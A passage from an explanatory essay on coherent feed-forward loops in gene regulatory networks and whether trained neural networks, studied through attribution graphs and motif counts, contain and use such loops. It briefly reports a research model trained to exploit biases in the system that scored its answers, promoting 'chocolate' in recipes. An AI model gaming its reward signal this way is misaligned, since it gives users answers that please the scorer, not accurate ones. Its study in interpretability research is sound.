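(P_A × P_B) × (P_B × P_C) = P_A × P_C,

because P_B multiplied by itself is always 1. This is the same as the correct sign for the direct link from A to C. If every link supports the target, every feed-forward loop is coherent.

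The coherent share understates how much evolution changed these networks. If a fraction q of the links have the correct sign, and the wrong ones are scattered at random, the coherent share is

(1 + (2q − 1)³)/2.

A coherent share of 0.519 corresponds to about 67 per cent of links having the correct sign, and 0.716 to about 88 per cent. Evolution without noise may therefore have started with about half the signs correct and fixed many of the rest, while hardly changing the number of coherent loops. Estrella Dzib and Holehouse did find that signs came to match the target better even without noise.

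These results support noise averaging, not persistence detection. Many agreeing inputs protect the output because they can outweigh a few connections that happen to be too strong or too weak. The networks received no brief signals to ignore. They also had no AND gate, because each gene adds its inputs, and no slow path to create a delay.

The model also provides little evidence about why the wiring exists. In the main experiments, every gene was connected to every other, so every possible loop was present from the start and evolution could change only the signs and strengths of the links. Noise also increased the share of positive feedback loops, which suggests that selection favoured consistent signs throughout the network and that coherent feed-forward loops were one consequence. The noise was also extreme, with a variance of 8 in the strong-noise condition, which made its standard deviation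 nearly three times its average.

### Explanations that do not involve filtering

Critics of the adaptive explanation have proposed several other ways feed-forward loops could become common. These are compatible with one another and with some selection for filtering, so the question is how much of the excess they explain.

#### Gene duplication

When a cell accidentally copies a gene, the copy usually keeps the original's links. Suppose A activates both itself and C. If the gene for A is duplicated and the copy, B, keeps these links, A and B activate each other and both activate C. If a mutation then destroys the binding site beside the gene for A, B no longer activates A, which leaves a coherent feed-forward loop in which B also activates itself. Duplication can therefore supply the loop's matching signs as well as its wiring, though if A had repressed itself instead, the loop would be incoherent.

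In 2006, Cordero and Hogeweg argued that feed-forward loops could be a side effect of the way genomes evolve. National Geographic's *Waiting for the Electrician, or Someone Like Him* describes their question as whether an abundance of loops could emerge spontaneously. Xiong and colleagues accept that duplication can increase the number of feed-forward loops, but note that nobody had shown this for the type 1 coherent loop. Their simulations allowed duplication in every condition, and AND-gated loops were still much rarer in the controls. This is good evidence that duplication alone is not enough to explain the AND-gated loop, at least if the simulated mutation rates are realistic.

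In humans, the number of loops that survive also seems to depend on what happens after duplication. *The impact of whole genome duplications on the human gene regulatory networks* compared regulators copied in ancestral whole-genome duplications with those copied in smaller duplications. Loops from whole-genome duplication were strongly conserved, while the number of loops involving the smaller duplications was consistent with the null model. This difference could reflect other constraints on those genes, so it isn't evidence that the surviving loops filter signals.

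#### Mutation and drift

If mutation often creates regulatory links, some will spread by chance, which biologists call drift, and some of those will complete a loop. *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity* (Lynch, 2007) argues that biologists interpret virtually every aspect of biodiversity as an adaptation, and that genome sequencing and population genetics have made this view untenable.

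The chance binding sites in the simulations show that this is plausible. Such sites may also explain many of the links that researchers record in real cells, depending on how weak a link databases will include. The neutral model of *E. coli* by Camas and Poyatos supports the same conclusion.

Mutation and drift explain the loop's wiring much better than they explain its AND gate. Without selection, the simulated networks had loops, but few of them were AND-gated. The *E. coli* motif counts do not record gates, so we cannot use them to work out how many of the *E. coli* loops still need an adaptive explanation.

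#### By-products of assembly

In 2006, Solé and Valverde made the broader argument, summarised in Allesina Lab's *Network Spandrels*, that motifs may be by-products of how a network was assembled. They would then be like spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces left over when a builder places a dome on arches. Someone may decorate a spandrel later, but it wasn't put there for decoration. A cell might similarly come to use a loop that arose only as a by-product.

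Estrella Dzib and Holehouse reply that their networks began with no special structure, and that the same evolutionary process produced far more coherent loops with noise than without it. This shows that noise can affect how many coherent loops evolve, but it does not refute the by-product explanation. Their model leaves out gene duplication, one of the main processes that could produce the loops as by-products. The coherent loops in their model also arise from a general preference for consistent signs, so one could call them by-products too.

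The loop may also be the wrong unit to study. National Geographic describes research in which no major step of information processing took place within the motifs themselves, and their genes mattered only as parts of much larger networks. The gate-breaking experiment avoids this objection for the simulated networks, because it changed one loop and measured the effect on the whole cell's fitness. Most loops in motif counts have not been tested this way.

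#### Ease of discovery

Two circuits can work equally well, yet evolution may find one more often because it takes fewer mutations or more likely ones. In *Differences in evolutionary accessibility determine which equally effective regulatory motif evolves*, Xiong, Gerstein and Masel (2021) simulated the evolution of networks selected to produce a pulse of protein. The two main solutions were the type 1 incoherent loop and a negative feedback loop, in which a protein's effects eventually reduce its own production. They performed about equally well, but the incoherent loop generally evolved more often because it was easier to reach early on. The study did not test the coherent loop, but it shows that a circuit can be common because it is both useful and easy to find. Researchers can measure how easy a circuit is to find separately, by sampling networks without evolving them.

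Widder, Solé and Macía (2012) argue in *Evolvability of feed-forward loop architecture biases its abundance in transcription networks* that the most common loops are the ones that can most easily gain new functions through mutation. They varied the link strengths and other parameters of each of the eight types, and calculated how likely each type was to produce each of six responses, such as a pulse or a gradual change. They predicted that the most common types would neither specialise in one response nor be equally likely to produce all six. Their predictions correlated with the relative abundance of the eight types at 0.91 in *E. coli* and 0.94 in yeast.

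This explanation has the advantage of covering the type 1 incoherent loop, which is also common but is not a persistence detector. However, the match is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on only eight types of loop and an odd choice in the formula. Widder and colleagues measured specialisation with kurtosis, a measure of how sharply peaked a distribution is, and predicted that a loop would be more common the closer its value was to a midpoint of about 1.3. But they ignored minus signs, so the incoherent loop's kurtosis of −1.7 counted as 1.7. If we keep the minus sign, the predicted share of that loop falls from 26 per cent to 5 per cent, and the formula no longer explains why it is common.

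Widder and colleagues reject both a purely functional explanation and a purely non-adaptive one. Evolvability might help explain why the type 1 loop was available so often, while filtering explains why some cells kept it.

### Can selection do it, and did it?

The simulations show that selection can produce the AND-gated coherent loop because the loop filters out harmful, brief signals. They were not meant to reconstruct the history of any particular loop. To apply the result to a real organism, we would need to know that its loop has an AND gate and a suitable delay, that the organism's ancestors often encountered brief signals, and that responding to those signals was harmful.

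Some natural circuits evolved under pressures other than noise filtering. *Evolution and Dynamics of Regulatory Architectures Controlling Polymyxin B Resistance* (Mitrophanov, Jewett and colleagues, 2008) describes a feed-forward architecture that gut bacteria use to control their resistance to an antibiotic. Compared with direct regulation, it switches on rapidly and off slowly. An AND-gated persistence detector does the opposite, so this circuit is unlikely to have evolved to filter brief signals. The flagella loop in *E. coli* likewise prolongs a response instead of delaying it.

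The arabinose loop is a better candidate, because its delay roughly matches the length of the spurious cAMP pulses that *E. coli* experiences. A direct test would be to grow bacteria with and without the loop together, keeping them otherwise as alike as possible, and see which leave more descendants. If the loop's benefit comes from filtering, it should help when there are brief pulses and be useless or harmful when there are none.

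Even if the loop proved clearly advantageous, that would show only that selection favors keeping it today. Duplication or drift could have created it long before it became useful. For the comparison with gradient descent, this means that biologists have shown how selection for filtering can produce the loop, but have not demonstrated a case in which it did.

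## Do trained neural networks contain coherent feed-forward loops?

Trained language models contain paths that fit the definition of a coherent feed-forward loop. But it is unclear whether they have more of these loops than their architecture alone would produce, and the evidence so far doesn't show that the loops have an AND gate. The best-known examples come from attribution graphs, which are easy to misread if you don't know how researchers make them.

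### How researchers make an attribution graph

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next one. Their attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and their MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position. MLP neurons are poor units for a wiring diagram because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

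In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) got around this by training a second network to imitate the MLP layers. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive at any moment, and many of them respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of Texas. Replacing the MLP neurons with these features gives a stand-in for the original model. The best stand-in for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts.

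To study one prompt, the researchers correct the stand-in's errors on that prompt and hold the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model. The stand-in then gives exactly the original output, and every direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The strength of the link from feature s to feature t is

link = aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is how active s is on this prompt and wₛₜ is the weight between the two features. If s has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, s contributes 2 to t. The total input to t is the sum of all these contributions, and t becomes active if the total passes its threshold.

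Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so an algorithm removes the features and links that contribute least to the output. With the default settings, this leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the share of the behavior they explain by 20 per cent. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links often remain, so the researchers group related features by hand to get a diagram people can read.

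### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin".

In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also have direct positive links to the Austin features. Dallas is A, Texas is B and Austin is C, and both paths from A to C have a positive effect. Lindsey and colleagues pointed out that this is a coherent feed-forward loop in Alon's classification. They gave another example from the same graph, in which the Texas features raise the score of "Austin" both directly and through features that promote saying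 "Austin".

The remark is part of a list of patterns the researchers often noticed. They did not count the loops, compare them with a null model or claim that the loops filter anything.

The researchers also changed the activity of features inside the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the indirect path is real.

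We learn less about the direct path from these experiments, because suppressing the Dallas features weakens both paths at once. In the California experiment, the Dallas features were still active, but their direct effect was too weak to make the model answer "Austin". However, the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features, so we can't tell how much the direct path normally matters.

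A similar loop exists in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. When someone asked this model for the best ingredient for a soup, features representing the biases promoted "chocolate" both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Lindsey and colleagues describe this route as quite weak, and other paths promoted "chocolate" more strongly.

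The researchers also found features that probably take part in incoherent loops. In late layers, some features become active just before the model outputs a particular word but make that word less likely, and there was one for "Austin". If the Texas features activate it, their effect through it opposes their direct effect, which makes "Austin" more likely. We therefore can't judge from a few examples whether coherent loops are more common than incoherent ones. The examples are also not a random sample, since the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A review by several research groups on Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, treats attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses to test with experiments on the model.

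### Why a transformer has shortcuts everywhere

A loop needs a direct path that skips the intermediate, and residual connections provide one almost everywhere. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing what came before. If x₀ is the input and f₁, f₂ and so on are the outputs of successive layers, the total after ten layers is

x₁₀ = x₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₀.

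The first layer's output is still part of this total when the eleventh layer reads it, unless a layer in between has cancelled that output. If the output of a Dallas feature reaches the layer that contains the Texas features, it also reaches every later layer.

Each feature writes to the total in one direction and reads from it in another, where a direction is a long list of numbers. Two features have no direct link only if the first one's write direction is exactly perpendicular to the second one's read direction. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√1000, or 0.03, where 1 means they are identical. Almost every earlier feature therefore has at least a weak direct link to almost every later one at the same position, so whether a loop exists depends on how strong a link has to be to count.

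The measurement method adds more shortcuts. Each feature in the stand-in can contribute directly to the output of every later MLP layer, and Lindsey and colleagues note that this makes layer-skipping links much more prominent. If the original model builds up a signal gradually over five layers, the stand-in may represent this as one feature with direct links to everything that follows, turning a chain in the original into shortcuts in the graph.

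### Why the graph does not reveal the gate

When a feature adds up its inputs, its threshold determines whether it acts as an AND gate or an OR gate, but the links in the graph are the same in both cases.

When the target is an output word, its threshold depends on the scores of the other candidate words. The model gives each candidate a score, the sum of the contributions to it, and the word with the highest score is the most likely. If the direct path adds 2 to the score of "Austin" and the indirect path adds 3, both paths are needed to exceed another word's score of 4, but either path is enough to exceed a score of 1. The same wiring can therefore act as an AND gate on one prompt and an OR gate on another. In a gene network, by contrast, the gate depends largely on the binding sites beside the gene, which stay the same from one signal to the next.

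The experiments on the Dallas prompt also don't show whether "Austin" needs both paths. The researchers suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which reverses its effect on its usual targets rather than just removing it. To test whether both paths are needed, they would have to set each path to zero separately.

Attribution graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they leave out any AND gate in the computation of those patterns, which might be where such a gate is easiest to build. How much one position attends to another depends on the product of what the model represents at the two positions, and a product is large only when both factors are. In a prompt about the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly by changing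 the attention patterns.

*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes an extension by the research group OpenMOSS that adds attention to the graphs for a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B. The extension lists the pairs of features that together make one position attend to another, so it could reveal some of the AND-like interactions that earlier graphs omit.

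### A count of loops in 99 graphs

The only large count of loops in attribution graphs seems to be an informal one from 2026, made with Michael J. Kenney's tool Circuit-Motifs, which Lin and colleagues list among their community projects. Kenney published the count in a forum post, which the forum's automatic filter rejected without assessing the statistics. The count has not been peer reviewed, and nobody appears to have repeated it independently.

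Kenney used 99 graphs, with 24 to 433 elements each, from prompts on subjects such as arithmetic, code and factual recall. He compared each graph with 1,000 randomly rewired versions and counted all sixteen patterns that three elements can form. The feed-forward loop was more common than expected in every graph, with an average Z-score of 25.7. He also ran one prompt through three models, Claude Haiku, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Their overall patterns were similar, scoring 0.86 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

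#### Cycles in the null model

These Z-scores are probably much too high, because the null model doesn't seem to have worked as Kenney describes it. In an attribution graph, every link runs from an earlier feature to a later one, so there can be no cycles or two-way links. Kenney writes that his rewired graphs obeyed the same rule, but he also reports that three-element cycles were significantly rare in 98 per cent of the graphs, and that several patterns with two-way links had average Z-scores between −15 and −17. Those results would be impossible if the rewired graphs had contained only forward links, because the real and expected counts of these patterns would both have been zero and their Z-scores undefined.

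The rewired graphs must therefore have contained backward links, which would make feed-forward loops look unusually common in the real graph. Suppose three features are each linked to the other two. If all the links point forwards, the features always form a feed-forward loop. If each link points in a random direction, six of the eight equally likely arrangements are feed-forward loops and the other two are cycles. The null model would then average 0.75 feed-forward loops where the real graph must have one.

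This small difference produces a huge Z-score in a large graph. With 1,000 such triangles that share no links, the null model would expect 750 loops, with a standard deviation of 13.7, while the real graph would have 1,000. That gives

Z = (1,000 − 750) / 13.7 ≈ 18,

even though the only thing the graph has shown is that its links point forwards. The Z-score for cycles would be −18. Kenney's results have much the same form.

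Kenney's null model also kept each feature's number of incoming and outgoing links, which random directions would not do, but the same problem occurs with that restriction. Suppose four elements have the links 1→2, 1→3, 2→3 and 3→4, which include one feed-forward loop. Only one other arrangement, 1→3, 1→4, 2→3 and 3→2, keeps each element's number of incoming and outgoing links. It has a two-way link and no feed-forward loop. A null model that allows both arrangements averages half a loop, so the original seems to have twice as many as it should. If the null model allows only forward links, the original is the only possible arrangement, so it has no excess of loops.

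This could also explain why the three models gave such similar results. Ten of the sixteen patterns contain a cycle or a two-way link, so any forward-only network would differ from this null model in broadly the same way, whatever it had learned. Comparison with a forward-only null model might still show an excess of loops, or it might show none.

#### What else the count leaves open

These graphs are dense enough to contain many feed-forward loops by chance. In one graph, for a prompt asking how to make a bomb, 876 links connect 69 elements, which is 37 per cent of the possible pairs. If those links were placed at random, all pointing forward, we would expect about 2,700 feed-forward loops.

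The count also ignores signs, so it does not distinguish coherent feed-forward loops from incoherent ones. Kenney examined six of the strongest loops in the Dallas graph individually. Five had only activating links. The sixth was incoherent because its direct link was inhibiting and its indirect path was activating. If no two of these loops share a link, 17 of their 18 links are activating, and assigning signs at random in that proportion would make about 85 per cent of the loops coherent, or 5.1 out of six. Six loops are too few to support a conclusion, but they provide no evidence that coherence is more common than the proportion of activating links would predict.

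The choice of stand-in mattered too. Kenney compared two kinds on 21 prompts. When the features could write to all later layers, a plain chain was slightly more over-represented than the feed-forward loop in 13 of the 21 graphs. When each feature could write only to its own layer, the loop came out ahead in all 21. (Kenney describes the chain as one element acting on two others, but the manual for igraph, a software library for analysing networks, defines this pattern as A acting on B and B acting on C.)

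### The wider dispute over null models

Biologists had a similar argument two decades earlier. In 2004, Yael Artzy-Randrup and colleagues criticised the motif counts of Milo and colleagues, including the one for the worm *C. elegans*, because the standard null model ignores the fact that nearby neurons are more likely to connect. The critics built a random network on a grid, with elements linked mainly to their neighbors, and showed that the standard test would find motifs there too. Milo and colleagues replied that this network did not reproduce the worm's full pattern of common and rare circuits.

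That reply addresses one alternative for the worm data, but the objection also applies to attribution graphs. Features may cluster by meaning, as neurons cluster by location. Dallas, Texas and Austin are all related, so features for any two of them are likely to be linked. Such clustering produces many triangles, and every triangle in a forward-only graph is a feed-forward loop. An excess of loops would mean little unless the null model preserved both the clustering and the direction of the links.

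Chen, Matejek and colleagues also warn, in *Algorithmic Tools for Understanding the Motif Structure of Networks*, that comparing a count with its expected value under a null model can be misleading. One reason is that the counts are not independent. For example, four elements with all six forward links between them contain four feed-forward loops, so one dense cluster can add many loops to the total. *Compression-based inference of network motif sets* (2023) proposes a method that doesn't require choosing a null model in advance. The method looks for the set of patterns that gives the shortest description of the whole network, so a loop counts as a motif only if treating it as a repeated unit shortens that description. Attribution graphs would be a natural place to try this, though the method would still need to account for the signs of the links.

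### Counts based on the weights

An attribution graph describes a model's activity on one prompt. Other researchers have looked for motifs in the connection weights, which stay the same for every input. Two such studies used networks without residual connections, where each layer connects only to the next. These networks cannot contain a feed-forward loop. If A is in layer 1 and B is in layer 2, C would have to be in layer 2 to receive a link from A and in layer 3 to receive one from B.

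Zambra, Maritan and Testolin (2020), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore counted patterns of four and five elements. They trained networks of three sizes, with three ways of setting the random starting weights, to sort artificial data into four classes. One dataset had a hierarchical structure, and the other consisted of independent clusters. Because every element was initially connected to every element in the next layer, they ignored the weights near zero, which were the majority, and searched for motifs among the rest.

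Zambra and colleagues found diamonds among the motifs, and note that diamonds are also common in the networks of signalling proteins inside cells. But the diamonds in Xiong and colleagues' simulations could filter signals only because one path was slower than the other. An ordinary layered network has no fast and slow elements, so the shared wiring is not evidence of a shared function. The way the starting weights were set also strongly influenced which motifs appeared, so some of the final structure may be left over from those weights rather than produced by gradient descent because it was useful.

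In *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2025) trained 350 networks to control a simulated hawkmoth in flight. Each network had to calculate the forces needed to move the moth from its starting state to its intended position. The networks had four hidden layers and about 330,000 weights each. The researchers repeatedly removed weights and retrained the networks until 2 per cent of the weights, or about 6,600, were left. They then compared each pruned network with 1,000 random networks that had the same number of elements and links in every layer.

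Chains of three and four elements were rarer than in the random networks. Patterns in which several links converge on one element or spread out from one were more common, as was the bi-parallel pattern, which has two paths side by side. The Z-scores were typically above 10 or below −10, and the results were similar across the 350 networks despite their different random starting weights.

These scores are less remarkable than they look, because the null model did not preserve each element's number of links. Suppose ten links lead into two elements. There are 20 pairs of converging links if each element receives five, but 45 if one receives all ten. Pruning that leaves a few elements with many links will therefore produce an excess of converging patterns by itself. All 350 networks also learned the same task and were pruned the same way, so the study can't show whether the task or the pruning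 made them alike. Pruning untrained networks in the same way would help separate these explanations.

Researchers might do better to count real feed-forward loops in a weight-sparse transformer, a language model in which most weights are zero. Lin and colleagues describe a tool for viewing the individual connections of one that OpenAI trained on Python code, but caution that the tool is not yet fully validated. Such a model still has residual connections, so researchers would need to compare its loop counts with a suitable null model, but they could work with the model's own weights instead of a stand-in.

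### Links that come from statistics

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compares very small trained networks with handcrafted ones with the same layers. It counts groups of elements in which every pair is linked and all the links follow one order. A group of three has the wiring of a feed-forward loop, and a group of five contains ten such loops. For one layout, the handcrafted networks had 13 to 23 groups of all sizes, depending on the inputs, while the trained networks had 32 to 365.

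This suggests that training can produce many more overlapping relationships than a human designer would use. But some groups in the trained networks had five elements, which direct connections between neighboring layers could not produce in a four-layer network. The links seem to be statistical relationships between the elements' activity, which can exist without a direct connection. The trained networks' results were also less stable. For five of the eight sets of inputs, their groups depended on how the analysis corrected for running many statistical tests, while the handcrafted networks' groups did not.

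### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks are in one respect a closer match for gene networks, because their connections can form cycles and their activity changes over time. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, tested every possible wiring of three or four neurons. They trained each of the 4,096 four-neuron wirings on all 65,536 functions that turn four binary inputs into one binary output. Each network ran for three time steps, and they trained each combination of wiring and function ten times from different random starting weights.

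Most wirings could learn only a few functions. The most capable ones had short cycles, in which two or three neurons act on one another in a ring. The number of connections and the numbers of two- and three-neuron cycles together predicted most of the variation in performance. In networks of up to 100 neurons, wirings without cycles did worse than random wirings with the same density of connections. Talpir and Schneidman suggest that cycles act as short-term memory, since they keep information in the network instead of letting it pass straight through.

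A feed-forward loop has no cycle, so it was not the wiring that helped most here. However, the inputs were free of noise, so a filtering circuit would have had nothing to filter. The researchers also fixed each wiring before training and let gradient descent change only the connection strengths. Their results therefore show which wirings gradient descent can use, but not which ones it would produce if it could also change the wiring.

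## Do the loops in trained networks filter noise?

There is no good evidence yet that coherent loops in language models filter noise, and it isn't clear what "noise" would mean there. In a large experiment on other artificial networks, incoherent loops resisted noise better than coherent ones.

### What would the noise be?

A transformer has no direct counterpart to the brief signal that a bacterium ignores, because it runs each layer once per token, in a fixed order. Suppose features A, B and C are in layers 3, 7 and 12. A's output normally stays in the running total until layer 12, where C reads it together with B's output. A cannot switch off while B is still building up, so the loop cannot distinguish a brief A from a lasting one.

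Moving from one token to the next is somewhat like time passing. A model might give less weight to a word that appears once than to a theme that runs through a whole paragraph. But it would need attention to compare the positions, because three features at a single position can't do so on their own.

#### Corrupted inputs

Misspelled, missing or irrelevant words are a more realistic kind of noise. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a ten-layer transformer without MLP layers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. When they corrupted the numbers at 40 per cent of the positions, the model still got half its answers right, although its training data contained no corrupted sequences. Five pretrained language models also answered some damaged prompts correctly.

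Training included no corruption, so gradient descent cannot have built this tolerance to reduce loss caused by corruption. The tolerance more likely comes from redundancy in the sequences. If the step between numbers is constant, any two intact neighbors are enough to calculate it. A trained network's robustness is therefore not evidence that training favored it.

Garg and Beck also switched off four, six or all eight attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) in one layer at a time. Accuracy averaged across layers stayed close to normal, though the average could hide a large drop from one layer. This is evidence of redundancy, but they did not look for feed-forward loops.

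#### Interference between features

Noise can also arise inside the model, much as intrinsic noise does in a cell. Language models seem to represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Because the features share neurons, each one slightly disturbs the readings of others.

Suppose the model has 1,000 dimensions and 100 other features are active, each with a strength of 1. Random directions overlap by about 1/√1000, so the interference in a reading of A has a variance of about 100/1000 = 0.1, or a standard deviation of 0.32. A reading of A could easily be 0.3 when A is absent and 0.7 when it is present.

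A coherent loop could help if C receives two readings of A, one directly and one through B, with independent errors. If C adds them and switches on above a threshold, the threshold that minimises mistakes is

1 + σ² ln[(1 − p)/p],

where σ² is the variance of the interference in each reading and p is the share of tokens on which A is present. If A is present half the time, the best threshold is 1. If A is present on one token in 100, there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a miss, and the best threshold rises to 1.46. This is close to the threshold of 1.5 that makes a summing neuron an AND gate. With it, C makes about 17 mistakes per 10,000 tokens, while a single path with its own best threshold makes about 57.

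Interference could therefore favor a coherent loop with something like an AND gate, even without a delay. But the calculation assumes that B passes on its reading accurately and that the two errors are independent, as noise averaging in a cell also requires. Some features regularly occur together, so interference is not truly random, and gradient descent can learn weights that cancel a regular error. To find out whether loops reduce interference, researchers would need to measure the errors on both paths in a real model.

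#### Networks in which time passes

Recurrent networks could contain a much closer match for the biological filter. Suppose B keeps 80 per cent of its value at each step and adds 20 per cent of A's. If A switches from 0 to 1 and stays there, B reaches 0.49 after three steps and 0.59 after four. If C is on only when A + B exceeds 1.5, it stays off during a pulse of up to three steps, switches on during a longer one, and switches off as soon as A does. Gradient descent could in principle learn the weights for this kind of persistence detection.

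Time also passes in spiking networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses as neurons do. *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks* (2026) examined how noise affects simulated networks that contain motifs such as feed-forward loops. In all four architectures, activity was most coherent at an intermediate level of noise. "Coherent" here means orderly firing across the network, not agreement between the signs of two paths. The result shows that noise can sometimes help a network, but we can't infer from it whether loops in trained networks ignore brief inputs.

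### An experiment that favored incoherent loops

In *Leveraging network motifs to improve artificial neural networks*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of loop directly. They analysed 882,000 three-element motifs and ran 97,240 training experiments on networks with fixed wiring. Their control was the collider, in which two elements act on a third but not on each other. Adding a link between those two elements turns it into a feed-forward loop.

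The project grew out of work on neuroevolution, which uses evolutionary search to choose a network's wiring as well as its weights. Zhang explains in *A 1,805-day exploration revealing how network structure shapes artificial neural networks* that the evolved networks differed in how well they learned and tolerated noise, but it was hard to control which motifs they contained. The researchers therefore built a collection of isolated motifs and sampled their parameters. Sampling revealed overall differences between coherent and incoherent loops but not what happened during the small updates of gradient descent, so they developed a second method to study those updates. They added the fixed-wiring experiments after reviewers asked how the behavior of single motifs related to that of whole networks.

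Networks rich in incoherent loops resisted noise better than networks rich in coherent ones, during training and when the researchers exposed the finished networks to noise. Incoherent loops could also represent a wider range of functions and were more numerically stable. During training, networks rich in coherent loops concentrated first on the regions where the output changed most steeply, while networks rich in incoherent loops learned more evenly. The tests ranged from standard reinforcement-learning tasks, in which a network learns by trial and error, to biological, chemical and medical applications.

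*Bio-inspired network structures for next-generation AI*, an account from Zhang's university, KAUST, links the two findings. Early in training, a network can't yet distinguish useful patterns from noise, so one that quickly concentrates on the steepest regions may learn from the noise.

If this is right, protection against noise is unlikely to be a general reason why gradient descent builds coherent loops. But the researchers chose the wiring in the fixed-network experiments, so those runs show how the loops behave, not which ones gradient descent would produce. Also, the comparison tests the biological filter only if the coherent loops had an AND gate and a delay, and the study's abstract mentions neither.

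#### Does gain explain the result?

Incoherent loops might have seemed more resistant to noise only because they responded less to any input. The gain of a circuit is how much its output changes when its input changes by one unit. If the direct path has a weight of 0.6 and the indirect path a weight of 0.4, the gain is 1.0 when the paths agree and 0.2 when they oppose each other. Variance scales with the square of the gain, so input noise with a variance of 1 produces output noise with a variance of 1.0 when the paths agree and 0.04 when they oppose each other.

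The incoherent loop passes on only 4 per cent as much noise, but it also reduces the signal to a fifth, so the signal is no easier to detect. Multiplying the opposing paths by five, to 3.0 and −2.0, restores the gain to 1.0 and makes the comparison fairer. In the table, A acts on B with a weight of 1, and the last row shows the effect of noise that arises in B.

| | Agreeing paths | Opposing paths | Opposing paths, rescaled |
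|---|---|---|---|
| Path weights | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and −0.4 | 3.0 and −2.0 |
| Gain | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Output variance from input noise (variance 1) | 1.0 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Output variance from noise in B (variance 0.1) | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.4 |

Once the gains match, the incoherent loop has no advantage against input noise and is 25 times as sensitive to noise in B. It does even worse when the elements respond gradually. With the original weights, the formula that Kontogeorgaki and colleagues derived for gene circuits gives an output variance of 0.42 for the coherent loop and 0.06 for the incoherent one. Dividing each variance by the square of that loop's gain gives 0.42 and 1.5. The incoherent loop cancels most of a steady signal but less of the fast fluctuations, because its indirect path responds too slowly.

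Lower gain might explain the experimental result, depending partly on how the researchers measured robustness. If they measured how much the outputs fluctuated, lower gain could account for the whole difference. But if a network chooses the action with the highest output, shrinking every output to a fifth of its size would not change its choices, so lower gain alone would not make its decisions more robust.

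Gain could also affect training. When gradient descent sends the error backwards through the network, the loop multiplies it by the same gain. In the example, if the output error is the same, the weights before an incoherent loop would receive updates one-fifth as large. This resembles training with smaller steps, which can slow learning but also make the network less sensitive to misleading examples. The apparent tendency of coherent networks to move quickly towards steep regions might therefore be another effect of their higher gain.

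Neither the abstract of the study nor the accounts by Zhang and KAUST mention matching the networks for gain. A difference in gain is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the result, though training can change the weights enough to remove an initial difference.

### How to test for an AND gate

We can test how C combines the two paths by switching each one on and off. The four measurements give

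interaction = f(both) − f(direct) − f(indirect) + f(neither),

where f is the activity of C when only the named paths are on. A positive interaction means that the paths together do more than the sum of their separate effects.

| How C combines the paths | Both | Direct only | Indirect only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly an AND gate | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Addition | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
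| OR gate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

To leave only the direct path on, researchers would keep A active but hold B at the value it has when A is off. To leave only the indirect path on, they would keep B at its normal value but subtract A's direct contribution from C's input.

Two paths that merely add to a word's score can look like an AND gate when researchers measure the word's probability. Suppose a word starts with a score of −4 and each path adds 3. The scores with neither path, each path alone, and both paths are −4, −1, −1 and 2, so the interaction is zero. If the only alternative is a word with a score of 0, the corresponding probabilities are 0.02, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.88, and the interaction is 0.36.

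#### Gates in GPT-2

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for AND gates, OR gates and simple addition in GPT-2 small, an early language model. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They also made a corrupted version of the prompt with a different name, so they could swap parts of the model's internal activity between the two prompts.

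They made the swaps in both directions. In noising, they ran the original prompt and replaced one connection's activity with its value from the corrupted prompt. This reveals a connection into an AND gate, because losing either input turns the gate off. In denoising, they ran the corrupted prompt and restored one connection's value from the original prompt. This reveals a connection into an OR gate, because either input is enough to activate it. Both methods reveal connections whose effects add together.

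For the direct path, noising measures f(both) − f(indirect), while denoising measures f(direct) − f(neither). The difference between the two effects is the interaction. In the AND example, noising changes the output by 0.9 and denoising changes it by 0.1, so the interaction is 0.8.

Chen and colleagues checked their classification by removing one or two connections to the same component. Removing one connection to an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one connection to an OR gate had little effect. They used KL divergence to measure damage as the shift in the model's predicted probabilities. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so removing two equal, additive connections can do four times as much damage as removing one. Some additive connections might therefore look partly like an OR gate.

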